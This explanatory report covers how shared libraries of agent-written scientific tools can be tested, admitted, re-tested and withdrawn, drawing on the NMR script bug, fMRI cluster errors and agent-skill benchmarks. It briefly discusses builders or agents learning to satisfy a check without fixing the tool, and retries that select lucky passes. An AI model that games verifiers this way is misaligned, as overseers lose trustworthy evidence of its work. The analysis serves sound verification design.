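Chemists often identify a new molecule with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. They calculate the values a proposed structure should give and compare them with the measurements. In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts that many chemists used for part of this calculation.

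The scripts read two kinds of output file and paired them by their order in the file list. But the Python function that listed the files used the order the operating system gave it. If the two kinds of file came in different orders, the scripts combined numbers that did not belong together and returned a wrong result.

In 2019, Jayanti Bhandari Neupane, Philip Williams and colleagues at the University of Hawaiʻi tested the scripts on four operating systems. According to ChemistryViews, the scripts gave wrong results on Ubuntu 16 and on one of two macOS versions. The team's corrected scripts sort the files properly and warn the user of possible problems.

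The Python developer Nathaniel Smith pointed out on the Python bug tracker (2019) that the people who wrote the code had tested it thoroughly and shown that it was correct on their own system. A reference case would have passed on that system too, so a platform needs to run its acceptance tests in every environment where callers will run the tool.

Researchers noticed the error because two calculations disagreed. Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies* describes how Yuheng Luo, a graduate student, recalculated values for Williams's group and got different numbers. If both calculations had used the same copy of the scripts on a platform's server, they would probably have produced the same numbers, right or wrong, and the researchers would have had no reason to investigate.

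Nobody knows how many papers the error affected. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected hundreds of studies* gives Williams's estimate of 150 to 160. That is close to the 158 studies that had cited the 2014 paper, but Vice notes that some of those may not have used the scripts. One chemist who had cited the paper said his group had not used the faulty script. The estimate is best read as an upper limit for the papers that cited the scripts. Papers that did use the faulty script are hard to check because chemists rarely state their operating system.

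### Three brain-imaging packages with one wrong assumption

Functional MRI estimates activity at many thousands of points in the brain. Researchers often look for clusters by keeping the points whose p-value is below some threshold, then testing whether a group of neighbouring points is larger than chance would produce.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this method in three widely used packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They ran 3 million random group analyses on scans of people at rest as if those people had been doing a task, so any effect the software found was false. A sound method should find a false effect in 5% of the analyses.

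The packages found false effects much more often than that. *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarised the false-positive rates for most of the methods as 15% to 40% with a loose threshold of 0.01, and 5% to 15% with a stricter one of 0.001.

Part of the problem in AFNI was a bug about 15 years old. The program simulated random noise to work out how large a cluster had to be, but handled the edges of the simulated image wrongly. This made the required size slightly too small. Eklund and colleagues' *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al.* (2017) gives the effect of fixing it in one example:

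| Threshold | False findings with the bug | After the fix | Expected from a sound method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31.0% | 27.1% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 11.5% | 8.6% | 5% |

The bug accounts for only about 15% of the excess at the loose threshold, and almost half of a much smaller excess at the stricter one.

Most of the excess at the loose threshold came from two assumptions built into all three packages. The first was that the similarity of noise at two points falls off quickly with distance, following a bell curve, and the second was that it does so in the same way throughout the brain. In real scans, the similarity extends further and varies from place to place, so noise alone produces large clusters more often than the packages' calculations predicted.

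Repeating an AFNI analysis in SPM would have changed the code but kept much the same assumptions, so agreement between the two would have been weak confirmation. A verifier that writes its own version of a biomedical tool could have the same problem if it uses the same textbook method as the builder.

Early claims about the damage were too high. The 2016 paper stated that its results questioned some 40,000 studies, which was roughly the size of the entire fMRI literature. Nichols regretted that number and made a rough calculation in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016):

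40,000 papers × 0.80 with original data × 0.59 that corrected for multiple tests × 0.79 that used clusters × 0.24 with a threshold of 0.01 or looser ≈ 3,600

The journal first declined to publish a correction, saying it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols lowered the estimate again, to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers.

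The widely repeated false-positive rate of "up to 70%" was also misleading. Cox and colleagues objected that it was the worst result from more than 3,000 simulations. By the same standard, the alternative method that the 2016 paper favoured would have had a rate of "up to 40%".

Not all of the 2,500 papers are wrong. Eklund and colleagues explain that a strong effect may well survive a better analysis, while one that barely passed the test deserves great scepticism. Nobody can check most of the results, because the researchers did not share their data.

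The number of callers would likewise overstate the damage from the comparison tool, because the error does not affect callers that only counted the genes that changed.

### Agents that build on faulty work

FeatureArc, a software benchmark in which agents extend their own earlier code, provides some evidence that errors can persist. After a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

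Wang and colleagues found that defects inherited from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages and fully explained 47.1%. Of 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with the whole feature working.

Some of this could reflect hard tasks, where an agent would fail every stage anyway. To allow for that, Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. Agents that had passed the previous stage succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for those that had failed it. Weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage, which explains part of the gap, but the same pattern appeared within every agent's own results.

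Testing only the newest part also missed errors. Of 273 runs that passed the tests for their last stage, 69 failed hidden tests of the whole feature. A platform that tests a new tool but not the older tools inside it could miss errors in the same way.

These agents had written the faulty code themselves and could read it. An agent that calls someone else's tool with only a short description to go on would probably notice even fewer errors, although a biologist's agent might recognise an implausible result.

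The benchmark does not cover agents that copy a tool as a pattern for a new one. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, come somewhat closer. They turned records of five earlier runs into a skill, varied how many of the five had succeeded, and gave the skill to an agent. The following are simple averages over two agents and three benchmarks of general computer tasks:

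| Source of the skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No skill | 53.0% |
| Five successful runs | 73.8% |
| One successful and four failed runs | 62.8% |
| Five failed runs | 45.7% |

Skills made only from failed runs did worse than no skill in all six comparisons. Just one success among the five runs raised the average above the baseline, perhaps because the skill then included a working procedure. A builder that copies one faulty library tool may have no working example to compare it with. However, these runs had failed a test, and an agent might copy a silent error either more or less readily than the steps of a failed run.

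### Skills that fit the topic but not the task

A tool can also cause errors when little is wrong with it. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmark tasks from software engineering, healthcare, finance and other fields, changing only the skill. If a run with one skill failed and a run with no skill or a similar skill succeeded, they examined whether the first skill caused the failure.

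They confirmed 307 cases. In 125, the agent failed the task, and in the other 182 it succeeded but used more tokens and more time, with at least one of the two more than doubling. The 125 failures had these causes:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task wrongly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The skill led to unsuitable software or settings | 13 |
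| The skill's procedure used up the available time or budget | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task at all | 2 |

Only two failures came from a skill that did not apply. Usually the skill was relevant, but the agent followed its examples or defaults where the task required something else, so better search would prevent few of these failures.

One case was a silent error much like the reversed sign. The task was to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of its GDP. Guided by the skill, the agent computed (exports − imports) ÷ GDP without multiplying by 100, so every value was a valid number but 100 times too small.

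The main cause of the slow runs was different, with the skill leading the agent to test or debug its work far more than the task needed in 67 of the 182. A platform that responds to errors by adding long checklists to every skill would cause the same delays for every user.

The 307 cases do not give a failure rate, because Dong and colleagues searched for failures among many possible comparisons. The evidence of harm is stronger for 38 of the 125 failures, in which the agent succeeded without any skill. In the other 87, the agent succeeded with a different skill, so it might also have failed without one.

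### Skills that pass alone and fail together

Acceptance tests normally examine one tool at a time. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests whether skills that work alone also work in pairs. Each skill is a block of trained numbers, not text or code, placed in front of a language model's input while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Six of the skills transform a string of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. The researchers trained each of the six skills three times on each of four models, making 72 versions. A test of each version alone would have admitted 70 of them.

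The researchers then put two skills into a single model call. All 27 ordered pairs interfered with each other on all four models, and average accuracy ranged from 0.9% to 6.4%. When they used two calls and passed the first skill's output to the second, average accuracy ranged from 88.2% to 100%.

Ordinary software tools usually run in separate calls, so this result gives little reason to expect them to interfere in the same way. The risk is greater for written skills that an agent loads together. In a test using instructions for editing a record, ten of 29 pairs still interfered on the largest model, including all six in which the order of the edits mattered.

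Replacing one skill with an equivalent could also stop a pair of skills from working together. On two models, skills reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% with the partners they were trained alongside. With newly trained partners that did the same job, the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone.

Ordinary tools can depend on each other's quirks too, as in the drug search with two reversed patterns.

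## Admission thresholds, re-testing and withdrawal

A platform that shares tools will admit some wrong ones, but it can estimate how many. Let p be the share of candidate tools that are wrong, a the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong tools that pass) and b the false-rejection rate (the share of right tools that fail). Of all candidates, a fraction pa are wrong and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − b) are right and pass. Therefore:

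share of admitted tools that are wrong = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)(1 − b))

Suppose one candidate tool in five is wrong. Let a be the share of wrong tools that pass a test, and b the share of correct tools that fail it. If the platform relies on the builder's own tests, with the FeatureArc rates of a = 0.7 and b = 0.23, then 18.5% of the admitted tools are wrong, only slightly below the 20% it would get with no test. With a check that has a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, 2.6% of the admitted tools are wrong.

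The result also depends heavily on p. If half the candidates are wrong, the better check leaves 9.5%. A platform can estimate p from its own records. It first measures a and b by submitting tools with seeded faults and tools it knows to be right. If a share r of all candidates then passes:

p = (1 − b − r) ÷ (1 − b − a)

With the better check, a pass rate of 78% gives an estimate of 0.2 for p. This estimate is too low if real errors are harder to catch than seeded ones, as they often are.

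### One pipeline's measured error rates

Few projects have measured how often a whole admission procedure accepts faulty tools and how often it rejects sound ones. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, measured both rates for tools that agents write to analyse X-ray data from space. Each new tool must pass seven automatic checks. One runs the tool's tests twice and requires the same outcome, and another scans for 35 phrases that typically accompany invented results. The code then goes to a reviewing model made by a different company than the model that wrote it.

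Zhou planted 65 defects. The automatic checks passed 47 of them, but the code review passed only one of those 47, which cut the false-acceptance rate from 72% to 1.5%. The review also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, a false-rejection rate of 58%. If 20% of submitted tools are wrong (p = 0.2), these rates mean that only 0.9% of the tools admitted at the first attempt would be wrong, but the platform would reject more than half of the correct ones. One miss in 65 is also compatible with a false-acceptance rate of about 8%, at which nearly 5% of the tools admitted at the first attempt would be wrong.

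The value of p for biomedical tools is unclear. Zhou cites a benchmark on which 215 of 222 agent-written tools gave wrong results on every held-out input. If p were that high, about three quarters of the tools admitted to a library would be wrong even after a check with a = 0.1 and b = 0.05. The closest biomedical figure comes from MedSkillAudit, which Li cites in the survey of skill libraries. In that audit, 57.3% of 75 medical research skills fell below the threshold for even a limited release. However, a skill can be unready for release without being wrong.

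### Five attempts at the same check

A high false-rejection rate matters less if builders can resubmit, and Zhou's pipeline allows five submissions by default. But wrong tools get five attempts too. If a wrong tool has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting through is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

At Zhou's rates, five independent attempts would admit 93% of correct tools and 7.5% of incorrect ones. Allowing five attempts is worthwhile for the platform because the share of admitted tools that are incorrect would rise only from 0.9% to 2.0%.

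Real attempts are not independent. If the check gives the same result for a tool every time, a wrong tool's chance of passing stays at 10% however often the builder resubmits it. If the builder learns from each rejection how to satisfy the check without fixing the tool, the chance can exceed 41%.

A faulty test can reject a correct tool however many times the tool is re-tested. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of test programs written by language models, found that programs that rejected everything caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections. The platform can detect such a program by running it on a tool known to be correct.

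*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment in which two models attempted 72 tasks and tried again when they failed a public check. Hidden tests then graded the answers.

| Model | First answers that passed the public check but were wrong | Later answers that passed but were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ornith | 17 of 54 (31%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
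| Gemma | 9 of 49 (18%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |

These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, but the admission formula predicts a rise like Ornith's. Tasks that need a second attempt tend to be harder, so p is higher among the retries.

The platform should count attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system that retries until something passes, without recording the failures, selects lucky results. It recommends tying each verdict to the exact version of the tool, the verifier and the computing environment. The platform can also test each resubmission on new withheld cases.

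### Checks that miss the same errors

A second check helps only if it catches wrong tools that the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of wrong tools and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same tools, together they still miss 20%, despite the extra work.

Language models used as judges are well short of independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models on a labelling task and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

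9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent judges (1 ÷ 0.39). All nine were wrong on about 51 in every 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The nine came from seven model families, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), so using different suppliers did not make their errors independent.

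Combining checks that use different kinds of evidence is promising because each may catch faults that the other misses. For example, a judge that reads the code may overlook an inverted fraction that a reference case would expose, while the reference case may miss an unsafe default that the judge would notice. The platform can measure how well two checks combine by running both on the same seeded faults and counting the faults that neither catches.

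Extra checks, like extra tests, also reject more correct tools. If seven checks each wrongly failed 5% of correct tools, and their errors were independent, together they would reject about 30% of correct tools.

### Choosing an admission rule

The simplest rule is a fixed overall score, such as the target of 9 out of 10 in ToolUniverse's generation loop. However, an overall score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If the five marks behind the score counted equally, a tool with 5 for functionality and 10 for everything else would score 9. A platform that uses an overall score should therefore also set a minimum for functionality.

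Requiring a tool to pass every check avoids this trade-off, and Zhou's pipeline works this way. But a tool can pass every comparison and still have a consistent error. When the pipeline reproduced 14 published measurements of the black hole system Cygnus X-1, all 14 agreed within three standard errors, but all ten values that depended on the strength of polarization were lower than the published ones. A rule that tested each value separately would have missed this pattern. The pipeline reported it, and a companion paper traced it to how the analysis weighted the data.

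A platform can instead ask for more evidence where an error would do more harm. Let q be the chance that a tool is still wrong after its tests, B the benefit of a right result and H the harm of a wrong one. Admitting the tool is worthwhile if (1 − q)B is greater than qH, which means:

q < B ÷ (B + H)

The limit on wrong results is 10% if a wrong result does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and 1% if it does 99 times as much. A check that leaves 2.6% of results wrong might then be good enough for a tool that suggests genes to study, but not for one that suggests drug doses.

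The number of callers cancels out of this formula because it multiplies both benefit and harm. It still matters in practice because a thorough test takes the same work whether ten people rely on the tool or 10,000. Popular tools also call for more caution because one error can make many studies wrong at once. ToolUniverse varies its review by where a tool came from, which is related to the chance of error but not to the harm an error would cause.

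Provisional admission lets people use a tool while evidence accumulates. In their overview of agent skills, Jiang and colleagues propose moving a skill from supervised to autonomous use after several reliable runs, and demoting it after a single safety violation. This works for faults that somebody will notice, but the reversed comparison tool could run a thousand times without incident, so promotion should depend on results that somebody has checked. Every result should also carry the "provisional" label, because an agent may pass on a number without the tool's description.

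A platform can also admit tools by measured usefulness, keeping those that help agents reach right answers. Popularity is a poor measure of usefulness. Li cites a benchmark on which the model Kimi K2.5 had a skill-use rate of 67% but gained only 0.6 percentage points. In another study, 39 of 49 public software skills brought no improvement and three made results worse. A fair measure compares the same agent with and without the tool on questions with known answers. Even with a fair measure, this admission rule disadvantages tools for rare tasks, such as research on a disease that few people study.

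### Checking at writing, in use and during maintenance

Li's survey classifies systems by when they check their skills:

| When | Kind of check | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At writing | Tests and trial runs | Voyager, LATM, SkillFoundry | A pass covers only the cases tried |
| At writing and during maintenance | A model's judgement | AutoRefine, AgentSkillOS | The judge's standards may drift, or builders may learn to satisfy it |
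| At writing and during maintenance | Undoing a change if results get worse | PSN | It detects only problems that affect the tasks it compares |
| In use | Removing skills that help too little | Wild-Skills, EffiSkill | Harmful skills stay until enough evidence accumulates |

Checking tools when they are written has the largest measured effect. Removing the verifier from the CoEvoSkills system lowered its success rate on SkillsBench from 71.1% to 41.1%.

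Maintenance had smaller effects. Without regular pruning and merging, AutoRefine's success rate on travel-planning tasks fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. Its library grew 4.5-fold, and its utilization rate fell from 0.71 to 0.08. SkillOps, which also repairs and retires skills, solved 79.5% of simulated household tasks with maintenance and 71.9% without it. These experiments used different tasks, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

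Maintenance probably helps partly by leaving agents fewer unnecessary skills to choose from. In a separate experiment that Li cites, agents chose the right skill 92% of the time from a library of 64 skills, but 64% of the time from a library of 256. Pruning can therefore improve results even if every skill is correct. None of these experiments used biomedical tools or counted how many wrong tools the library held.

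Small re-tests can be noisy. PSN, for example, reverts a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. Suppose each task is scored pass or fail, the old version passed all three, and both versions have a true success rate of 80%. The new version has a 49% chance of failing at least one task, which is enough to trigger the rule, so PSN would undo about half of such harmless changes. Using more tasks would make the rule more reliable but require more computation.

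### Light checks or strict ones

The best argument for light checks is that an agent that cannot find a tool will do the calculation anyway, with a script it writes itself. If 20% of such scripts are wrong, even a library where 18.5% of the tools are wrong does slightly better on average. Light checks also let a platform cover more methods and offer them sooner. Users then try the tools in ways that no tester thought of, as the Hawaiian chemists did with the NMR scripts.

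Users mostly report errors they can see. The AFNI bug, for example, lasted about 15 years although the software was widely used. Agents may also copy a faulty tool's error into new tools. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, describes this risk for wrongly accepted results in general.

How much testing a tool needs before admission depends on whether a caller would notice its faults. A file converter that might crash can reasonably enter with a provisional label after automatic checks. A new statistical calculation needs reference cases and expert review before anyone else relies on it, because its errors are likely to go unnoticed.

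### Versions and re-testing

An admitted tool can go wrong even if its code stays the same, because a database, software package or model it relies on has changed. Jiang and colleagues advise callers to pin their version, which means using one exact version until they choose to change. They recommend this mainly to protect against malicious updates, but it also keeps a long analysis consistent. For a scientific tool, callers have to pin the database release and the model as well as the code.

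Pinning a version also preserves its errors, so the platform must be able to withdraw a bad version. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) describes a library that keeps old versions on disk but runs only the newest, and records every admission decision in a history file. A scientific library could let users run an old version to reproduce a published result, with a clear warning if the platform has withdrawn that version. In Zhou's pipeline, each tool enters the code repository as a single change, so a person can promote or revert it in one step.

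After any change to a tool, the platform should rerun the tool's old test cases and retest the tools that call it, because a repair that works in one place can fail in another. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, for example, one small model's trained skills, once repaired, reached 90.4% accuracy in the combinations used for the repair but only 10.4% when other skills ran before them.

Changes in outside software are easier to handle if the platform watches for new releases. In *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), a maintenance agent receives the existing skills and the official list of code changes in a release, then updates only the instructions and scripts that the release affects. Databases and remote models may change without notice, so the platform also needs scheduled tests. If a tool is used 200 times a day and a database update makes its results wrong, a weekly test will detect the problem after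 an average of 3.5 days, by which time the tool will have returned 700 wrong results. A nightly test reduces that average to about 100.

### Withdrawing a tool

Gao and colleagues say ToolUniverse has regular maintenance, a bug-reporting system, and optional logging of tool calls and their inputs. Logging matters most when a tool turns out to be wrong, because without it the platform has no record of who used the tool. In Zhou's pipeline, each output also includes a record of the tool and earlier outputs used to produce it, so a person can trace an error into later results.

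This invented case, with invented numbers, shows how a withdrawal might work for the reversed-comparison tool. Suppose its fraction was correct until version 1.2, when an agent tidied the code and nobody reran the reference cases.

1. **Report.** Two weeks after the release, a biologist notices that a gene known to rise under dexamethasone appears to fall. The report includes the identification number of the tool call.
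2. **Confirmation.** A maintainer runs the airway reference case and gets −2.63 for *CRISPLD2* instead of +2.63.
3. **Quarantine.** The platform blocks new calls to version 1.2 and to a drug-search tool that contains it. Callers see the reason. The platform does not silently switch them to another version, which could mix results with opposite signs in one analysis.
4. **Dating the error.** The maintainer runs the same case on every stored version. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 pass, so only results from 1.2 are affected.
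5. **Finding the results.** The log shows 600 calls by 40 groups, 150 of them through the drug-search tool. Provenance records lead to another 90 saved results that used those outputs.
6. **Repair.** The maintainer corrects the fraction in version 1.3 and runs all the old cases, with the airway case now a permanent test. The platform also recalculates any stored drug records made with version 1.2 before it releases the drug-search tool from quarantine.
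7. **Notification.** All 40 groups receive a list of their affected calls. The notice explains that the log fold changes have the wrong sign but that the p-values and the total number of changed genes are correct. Users can reverse the signs in a saved table, but they must redo any pathway analysis or drug search based on it.
8. **Record.** Version 1.2 stays in the archive, marked as withdrawn, with a link to the explanation.

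The platform notifies every group that called the tool, because the log shows who called it but not which part of the output they used. The platform also needs to post a public notice, since some users may have turned logging off or received the results from somebody else.

There is little evidence on how well withdrawal works in real shared libraries. The closest figure in Li's survey is for malicious skills rather than mistaken ones. Researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in public registries, and 93.6% of them were gone after the researchers reported them. But removing a skill from a registry does not delete users' installed copies or correct their saved results. ToolUniverse does not appear to have published how often its re-tests find a fault, how long a faulty tool stays available, or how many affected users it reaches.
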